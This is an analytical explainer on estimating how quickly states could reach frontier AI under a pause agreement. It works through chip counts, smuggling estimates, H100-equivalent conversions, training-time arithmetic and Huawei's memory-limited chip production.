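# Comparing how fast states could reach frontier AI: chips, fabrication, cloud access, power and talent

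## What a national AI breakout estimate measures

A national AI breakout estimate measures how long a state would need to go from its current AI, or the AI an international agreement allows it, to a more capable level that the analyst specifies in advance. Interest in these estimates comes mostly from people who want governments to be able to limit or pause AI development. If one party to a pause withdraws or cheats, the others have roughly the estimated time to notice and respond.

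Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A developer produces one through a training run, in which many thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. These AI chips, or accelerators, are built for that kind of arithmetic, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and almost all of them come from a single company in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field. Analysts measure the size of a training run by how many arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 operations and its later GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many.

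Progress also comes from ideas, such as better training methods and better data, which let a developer get more out of the same chips but are much harder to count. A large stock of chips fills buildings and draws a great deal of power, whereas an improved training method can be written in a notebook. Chip production is also concentrated. Belfield points out that many steps in making chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, against 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI work. It proposes finding existing chips, tracking new ones and inspecting their use, but for research it has to rely on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers. A breakout estimate can therefore use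 counts for chips, but must rely largely on judgement for knowledge.

### The nuclear original

The term "breakout" comes from arms control. In the debate over Iran, it meant producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* puts that amount at about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 percent. Breakout time depended on Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, and the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers limited both. Iran could install up to 6,104 centrifuges, use up to 5,060 of them for enrichment, and keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), these limits meant that for at least ten years, Iran would have needed a year or more to break out using its declared plants.

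Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the one-year figure was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had also become "an important political yardstick" for judging the deal.

The figure measured only the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that Iran would still have had to shape the metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. A state is also unlikely to run such a risk for a single untested weapon, and building several would take more material and time.

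The deal is effectively dead. By March 2022 the US breakout estimate had fallen to as little as one week. State Department officials also judged that a return to the deal's limits would not have restored the full year, because Iranian engineers had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges, and removing the machines would not undo that experience.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) applies the term to AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. The paper describes breakout time as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. It also applies the term to intermediate steps, such as making an advanced chip or building a covert data centre, and lists all of these as research questions without answering them. In what follows, a breakout is a state's move,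 open or secret, from the level an agreement permits to a defined forbidden or frontier capability. Breakout time is the time from the decision to make that move until the state reaches that capability.

### A pause built around breakout time

An essay of September 2026, timed for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, set out how to design an AI pause modelled on the Iran nuclear deal. It would base the pause on how long a team would need to reach dangerous AI, whereas most pause proposals fix a level, such as no model more capable than today's best or no training run above a certain size. Negotiators would first agree on what counts as gravely dangerous. The essay suggests AI that improves itself with no human researchers involved, or AI that could help someone create and release a deadly new virus. The negotiators would then set the permitted level low enough that a skilled and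 well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach the danger.

Negotiators could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by letting each party hold fewer chips, and a stricter limit on one could allow a looser limit on the other. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the supervising body would lower the limit on models to restore the lost time.

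The target of two to three years is a safety margin, not a calculated figure. It is meant to give governments at least one real year to react. Because any estimate is likely to be badly uncertain, the essay favors aiming for three years and getting one over aiming for one and getting four months. By the essay's own guess, fully self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the pace of the time, so freezing the frontier would already have missed the target. Its most drastic suggestion is therefore to destroy the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the strongest systems, including GPT-6. Even this would push the starting point back only as far as the best models with public weights, which trailed the leading closed models by six to eight months.

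The comparison with Iran fails in two ways. AI models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way goes faster than the fifth before it, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up work on the other half. The Iran deal also bound a country that had no bomb, while large numbers of AI chips already exist and nobody monitors them well.

Enriching uranium also takes less work towards the end. The Congressional Research Service notes that material Iran has already enriched to 20 or 60 percent needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade. But a strong AI model helps speed up AI research, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. An analyst who projects today's rate of AI progress forward will therefore overstate the time left, by an amount that is hard to know in advance.

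### Four things to fix first

Two analysts can use the same chip counts and reach very different breakout times without either making a mistake. An estimate means little unless it specifies the target capability, the starting point, the time horizon, and whether the state acts openly or in secret.

Depending on the target, the estimate can range from hours to years. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). As an illustration, suppose a state has only that site, and it completes exactly 20 such runs a month. By simple scaling, the site would pass 10^24 operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about two hours. A run of GPT-4's size would take a day and a half. A run the size of Grok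 4's, which at about 5 × 10^26 operations was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, would take over five weeks, and a run of 10^28 operations about two years. An analyst who sets the target as "the frontier" also has to give a date, because the frontier keeps moving while the state works unless an agreement holds it still elsewhere.

The amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for capability, so a breakout estimate also depends on the state's starting point. A state that already has a strong model and knows how it was built may need only some further training, while one that has to rediscover the methods needs much more than a single training run. Barnett and Scher warn that if models able to automate AI research already exist, breakout time could be very short even with little compute.

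A state's breakout time can be longer or shorter than its lag behind the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this using inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. For both figures to hold, about 81 percent of the follower's early progress has to come from methods that spread from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. If the same follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, the catch-up time drops to 4.4 months. These figures don't measure any real country, but they show that compute can determine whether the breakout time is longer or shorter than the lag.

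The time rivals have to respond also depends on whether the breakout is secret. In an open breakout, the state uses every chip it can reach, and its rivals know from the first day. A secret breakout, sometimes called a "sneak-out" in the nuclear literature, is slower because the state can use only what it can hide, but its rivals lose whatever time passes before they find out. An open breakout that takes one year leaves them up to a year to act, while a secret one that takes two years and goes unnoticed for twenty months leaves them four months. The Iranian figure covered only declared plants, although US officials long thought Iran more likely to use covert ones. How much AI hardware a state could conceal is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges a site with the power of 100,000 leading chips difficult but not impossible to hide. In Gan's model, the time left for a response also shrinks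 as a pause goes on.

An estimate's horizon is the period in which the state could act. Over three months, a state can use little beyond the chips it has already installed. Over five years, it might build power stations and chip factories, so a plant that adds nothing to the three-month estimate could be the largest factor in the five-year one. A breakout time quoted without a horizon often rests on an unstated assumption that the state's resources stay fixed.

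### The basic formula

With those choices made, the simplest estimate is a division:

**time = training arithmetic ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)**

Chip counts need a common unit because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any chip's rated performance as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to this unit by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind that uses only eight binary digits for each number. For example, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or about two and a half per chip.

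The last term is needed because chips don't sustain their rated speed. They wait for data from memory or other chips, and some of them fail. A share of 40 percent is a reasonable working figure, though Scher and colleagues assumed 50 percent for their cost estimates.

For example, a state might have one million H100-equivalent chips (H100e) and a training target of 10^28 operations, about twenty times the number used to train Grok 4. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of it, the state gets 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^20 useful operations a second. The run then takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes ten times as long, almost eight years.

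These results are illustrations, and they change considerably with the assumptions. The assumed speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit, so a developer able to train the whole model that way would finish in about 145 days. If the chips ran at 50 percent of their peak speed instead of 40, the run would take 231 days instead of 290. The eight-year result is best taken to mean that the state cannot reach this target with these chips. No developer would let a run go on so long if better chips or methods were likely to arrive in the meantime, and Epoch AI uses this kind of trade-off between starting now and waiting to estimate how long a training run can sensibly last. Waiting would gain the state less under an agreement that froze both chips and methods.

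The same division also helps in setting limits. Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. At the speed and use assumed above, 16 H100e would take about five years to reach the banned 10^24 operations.

A chip's rated speed doesn't fully measure its usefulness. Running a model, as opposed to training one, depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 to account for this. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Developers now also run models at large scale during training to generate practice data, so two states with equal H100e may not be equally able to reach frontier AI.

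The larger omission is the computing needed beyond the one successful training run that the formula covers. Researchers also run experiments to decide how to set up the run, generate data for it, and make attempts that fail. This work can use more computing than the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* finds that GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 in its final training run but probably more in total, including experiments, during a period when OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year. If the omitted work needed three times as much computing as the final run (an invented figure) and had to share the same million chips, 290 days would become a little over three years. A state that already had a tested training recipe could skip much of that work.

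## Counting the AI chips a state already has

The formula requires a chip count, but nobody keeps a full register. Analysts estimate a national stock by listing known data centres, tracing chips from the makers' sales to the owners, or combining customs records with domestic production. Epoch AI maintains a dataset of each kind. China's share of world AI compute is about 15 percent in the data centre list, just over 5 percent in the ownership data and about 10 percent in the customs data. The US share is above 70 percent in all three. An analyst who relies on one headline figure for China can therefore be off by a factor of nearly three.

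### Known data centres

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems from company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers, and records of notable AI models. The dataset includes only systems that were on a single campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when they opened. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in the dataset and China 15 percent. Epoch AI, which hosts the data, gives the same shares for May 2025.

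Unlike the other methods, this one shows where chips are and how many sit together, which matters for a breakout estimate because a training run needs many connected chips. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's, and adding one large site can noticeably change a country's share. Pilz and colleagues consider the national shares robust because they checked them against other data. They are less sure of the trend over time. China's share rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022 and then fell, but they say the peak may only reflect poor coverage.

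Data on China are especially incomplete. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned sites because so little is known about the sites there.

The 15 percent also depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues calculate national shares from 16-bit speed, by which the known American systems are 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones. The same systems come to 850,000 H100e for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union, an American lead over China of 7.7 to 1. Counting only those three, China's share would be 16 percent by 16-bit speed and 11 percent in H100e. The shares differ because the paper calculates H100e by dividing each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100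 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100, and the figures suggest that much of the Chinese hardware in the dataset lacks an 8-bit mode.

A newer Epoch AI list concentrates on very large sites. In July 2026 it contained more than 60 that were operating or under construction, three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together they represented about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the compute deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Such a list will miss much of the stock of a country that spreads its chips over many smaller sites.

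### Sales and ownership records

Chip makers report revenue, and a few very large customers buy most of the chips. Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips each designer sold, then divides them among the buyers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25 percent, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

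This method covers far more of the world's chips than a list of data centres does, and it comes with error ranges. The estimate for Google's own TPUs is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. But the method records only who owns a chip, not where it is or who uses it. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out chips from smaller Chinese makers, because the sales data cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). The data start in 2022 at the earliest, and in 2024 for some designers.

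Sales figures overstate a state's working capacity because chips are sold before they are running. Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, which can happen when the chip reaches the company that assembles the server. Assembly takes time, and installation can take further weeks or months. The faster sales grow, the larger the share of chips still waiting to be used. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if chips took three months to go from sale to operation (an assumed delay), about a quarter of all the compute ever sold would not yet be running.

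### Customs data and domestic production

Epoch AI published its customs-based estimates in October 2026. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

General trade statistics are a poor guide to AI chips. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that customs codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Many chips also seem to cross borders inside finished machines, so counts of chip imports miss them. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American think tank AEI, found that reported chip imports and domestic production together account for only about half of US chip consumption. AI chips are easier to track because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones, so most shipments start there. The Taiwanese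 news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's estimates rely on this concentration.

何 also puts China's share at about 18 percent by number of chips, compared with 10 percent by computing power. By these figures, the average AI chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

A customs record shows where a shipment went, but the chips may since have moved on. Even when the record is correct, an analyst may have to decide which state's total should include the chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 and more memory, so these chips count as about 600,000 H100e. UN trade data treat Hong Kong and the mainland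 as separate territories, but a breakout estimate should probably include the chips in China's total, since Beijing could let them in at short notice.

### Why the shares differ

| Method | Period | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known data centres | March to May 2025 | 16-bit speed of known systems in the country | 15% | about 75% |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | H100e owned by the country's companies, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | 71% for five companies alone |
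| Customs and production | 2022 to 2026 | Compute that ended up in the country | about 10% | 72% |

Smuggling accounts for most of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies about 1.2 million H100e of legally imported and domestically made chips, and a total of about 1.9 million. The same estimates imply a world stock of 20 to 22 million H100e, so including the smuggled chips raises China's share from just under 6 percent to about 9 percent. The share would be about 7 percent with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling and about 13 percent with its high one. The customs-based figure of 10 percent is well within that range.

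The gap between 10 and 15 percent is harder to explain, but much of it comes from the unit of measurement, as the H100-equivalent (H100e) figures for the same data centres show. The data centre figure is also the oldest and has the least complete coverage. There is little reason to use it as China's share for a breakout estimate in late 2026, though the site-by-site data behind it are still useful.

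The American figures agree more closely, but they measure different things. The 75 percent figure covers known systems in the country, and the 72 percent figure covers everything delivered there since 2022. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, some of it in data centres abroad. The US share also seems to be rising, as the country reportedly received 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. An error of five percentage points barely changes an estimate for the United States but can halve or double one for China.

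### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock. Epoch AI made separate estimates from both ends of the trade and combined them.

At the export end, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or disappeared. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Epoch AI reduced the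 total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that authorities and journalists had found about 25 percent of the smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting median was about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

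The combined range is narrower than either of its parts, partly because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results. Averaging reduces error most when the two sets of evidence are independent, but these overlap, since some of the same chips may appear in both. A cautious analyst might widen the range to roughly 200,000 to 2 million. Two earlier estimates give similar numbers, but they offer limited support because all three share a source. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI drew on the same work for its model of the Chinese market.

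Trade records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The conversion is rough, and investigators may already have known about some of these servers. The difference supports the view that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million.

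*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research centre, compares an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The comparison is right about the quantity, but the smuggled chips are probably not all in one place. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A government would have to find and gather the chips before using them for one large training run.

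### Chips a state could hide before an agreement

A state that expected an agreement might also set chips aside in advance so that inspectors never counted them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well.

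The same project also gives figures of 1.5 million and about 500,000 H100e. These are compatible, because the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, and 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 1.5 million is the project's median estimate of what a secret project could have, before accounting for the chance of detection. The 500,000 is what such a project has in one branch of the scenario. Under the working assumptions from the basic formula, a run of 10^28 operations would take 193 days with the larger stock and 580 with the smaller, so an analyst who quotes either figure should say which it is.

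These are forecasts for a much larger world stock under stricter enforcement, not measurements of what China has hidden today, and members of the project disagreed about them. Past smuggling suggests that the upper end could be too low if enforcement stayed as it was. Subtracting the 300,000 H100e in public allegations from Epoch AI's median of 660,000 leaves about 360,000 that nobody has publicly traced. That is about 1.7 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, although smugglers had more than a year to accumulate it.

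### Converting to one unit

**Exaflops.** Chinese officials usually report total computing capacity in exaflops, or 10^18 operations a second. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. That equals almost 10 million H100e if the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 5 million if it refers to 8-bit. A total that combines systems rated at different precisions can't be converted correctly with a single factor.

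Similarly, the H100e has no standard definition, as Pilz and colleagues warn. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. Pilz and colleagues follow roughly this rule for their national totals but use 16-bit speed throughout for their forecasts of the largest systems.

**Rated and achieved speed.** Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed. Epoch AI cautions that the ratings may not reflect real performance, so the working assumption that chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed may be too high for Huawei's. If Huawei's chips achieved only 25 percent (an invented figure), a million H100e of them would do the work of 625,000 H100e running at 40 percent.

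Nvidia's A100, from 2020, counts as less than a third of an H100, while Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as 2.3 H100s. A count that treats all chips as equal can therefore be several times too high or too low. Leaving out chips more than two years old barely changes a world total, because at 3.3-fold annual growth they make up at most 9 percent of it. The omission matters more for a country that has had trouble buying new chips.

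**Planned sites.** Epoch AI's table of clusters also includes unfinished projects. It lists a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100e, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls the campus figure a very rough estimate based on the stated power capacity and completion year. The table lists a Reliance Industries site in India at 1.1 million H100e, more than all the operating American systems in the 2025 dataset combined. Some entries overlap. A separate row for a later phase of Stargate UAE covers part of the same Abu Dhabi campus, so adding up the rows would count that part twice.

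Estimating the number of chips from a site's power use can also give too high a count. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling need power too, so dividing the site's total power by the rating of one chip gives about double the true number.

### A counting procedure

1. Fix a date, and decide whether to count chips in the country or chips its companies own. For a breakout, start with the chips in the country and deal with foreign control separately.
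2. Take the most recent ownership or customs total in H100e. Use one as the main count and the other as a check, and never add them together.
3. Add smuggled chips as a range if the main count leaves them out.
4. Remove planned capacity and chips still awaiting installation, and list them separately with expected dates.
5. Compare the result with known data centres, after adjusting for their coverage.
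6. Report a low, central and high figure, and apply achieved speed only when calculating the training time.

The ownership data give China about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that figure could be wrong by 20 percent either way, roughly the uncertainty in Epoch AI's count of Google's TPUs, adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a range of about 1.3 to 3 million, before subtracting chips not yet installed. The customs share of 10 percent would mean 2 to 2.2 million. Known Chinese data centres had 110,000 H100e in March 2025. If they held 10 to 20 percent of China's total, and that total grew at the world's rate for the next nine months, China would have had about 1.3 to 2.7 million by the end of the year, though its stock probably grew more slowly.

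So the estimate for China could reasonably be off by a factor of about one and a half in either direction. If every chip could work on the same training run, 10^28 operations would take 153 days with the central estimate, 223 with the low one and 97 with the high one. For the United States, an error of about 20 percent seems reasonable, since its share of the world total is fairly stable and most of the uncertainty is in the total itself.

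These ranges apply only to the end of 2025, and a count goes out of date quickly. Sales of new compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If China's stock grew between 1.5-fold (an invented low case) and 3.3-fold during 2026, the range at the end of that year would be about 2 to 10 million H100e. Using a year-old count can therefore add about as much uncertainty as smuggling does. Epoch AI updated its sales and import data in November 2026 (*AI chips*), so an analyst working now can avoid most of that error.

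## Estimating the chips and power a state can add

A chip count covers one date, but a breakout may last long enough for a state to install many more chips. It can add them only as fast as the production step with the least capacity allows. An estimate should also leave out any supply that would stop once the breakout began, because other governments would have little reason to keep selling chips, memory or machines to a state that had just broken an agreement with them.

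### The production chain

A company such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei first designs the chip. Most designers have no factory and send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

The foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which use light to project the pattern. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. In a 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

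Each wafer holds many copies of the processor, called dies, and some have defects. If defects land at random, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−dA), where A is the die's area and d is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of a phone chip's 137 mm² dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would. About 18 percent of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 would work, compared with 35 percent of the 400 mm² dies in its 2026 chip, by the same formula and defect rate. These aren't SMIC's actual yields, but the difference is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

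High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside the processor. Without it, the processor is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM, and the Chinese company CXMT is only beginning to produce it in quantity. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a base of very fine wiring. Finally, the chips go into servers, which go into a building with enough power and cooling.

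The yearly addition is then:

**H100e added = H100e per chip × the smallest of (chips the logic dies allow, chips the memory allows, chips the packaging plants can finish, chips the new sites can power)**

Suppose a state has enough logic dies for 500,000 chips a year, memory for 240,000, packaging for 400,000 and power for 300,000 (all invented figures). It can add only 240,000 chips a year because memory is the scarcest input. Doubling its supply of logic dies would not change that total, but doubling its memory would raise it to 300,000, the most chips the state can power.

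The narrowest step has moved in this way for American chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held them back in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging plants, and memory became the main shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Advanced logic was less of a problem. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that the four largest designers used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. A government that needed AI chips quickly could get more wafers by ordering its foundries to stop making phone chips. It would gain much less by redirecting HBM, because almost all HBM already goes into AI chips.

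### Huawei's production in 2026

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and Epoch AI's report on Huawei shows how to estimate output from the production chain. Its median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that figure reaches only 6 percent.

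Epoch AI got the 1.5 million figure by adding up Huawei's sources of memory. The H100e column below is a rough calculation from the chips' rated speeds, and the last column is a judgement about what a breakout would change.

| Memory source | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100e | After a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Continues |
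| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Ends when the stock runs out |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Continues |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Uncertain |

The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative. The total is better supported, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million.

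The amount of this output a state could use depends on which supplies the breakout cuts off. Under the working assumptions from the basic formula, 880,000 H100e would complete a training run of 10^28 operations in about 11 months. The 500,000 H100e that use Chinese memory would need 19 months, and the 120,000 that use Chinese HBM would need more than six and a half years. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing the user's input, because this stage of running a model needs less memory bandwidth. It is unclear how well the chip would perform in a large training run, so the 19-month estimate may be too optimistic.

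Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei also obtained logic dies from abroad. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, despite the export controls. A state that expected an agreement could likewise stockpile memory and logic dies, and an inspector who counted only finished chips would miss them.

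Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, design AI chips too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the compute in China's AI chip output, which would put national output for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e. Adding this to the central estimate of 1.9 million at the end of 2025 gives about 3 million, not counting new imports or smuggled chips. Growing at the world's rate of 3.3-fold would have required about 4.4 million new H100e in one year, so the upper end of the earlier range for late 2026 now looks too high.

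### Memory and chip performance to 2028

Epoch AI projects Huawei's output without foreign memory using forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. The forecasts rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as rivals grow. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would reach around 1 million H100e a year in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's.

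In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much compute. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's constraint begins to shift from memory supply to the performance of its chips.

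That conclusion concerns Huawei's ability to compete with Nvidia. Assessing a breakout requires knowing which input would raise Huawei's own output, and in this model that is still memory in 2028. Epoch AI tests a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide that year. Huawei's output rises in proportion to its total memory supply, from just under 1 million H100e to roughly 11 million, still only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The extra memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. The calculation also seems to assume that SMIC could supply logic dies for all the additional chips.

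Eleven percent would leave Huawei far behind as a competitor, but it could be ample for a state breaking out toward a fixed target. One year's output of 11 million H100e would complete the 10^28 run in under four weeks, while 1 million would take 290 days. If an agreement freezes the frontier, the state only has to reach that level, however many chips Nvidia makes.

The forecasts also depend on imported equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* notes that Ascend chips come from factories with tens of billions of dollars' worth of American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. CXMT's expansion will probably need more foreign machines, spare parts and servicing. After an open breakout, existing factories could keep running for some time, but an analyst shouldn't assume that the growth planned for 2028 would still happen.

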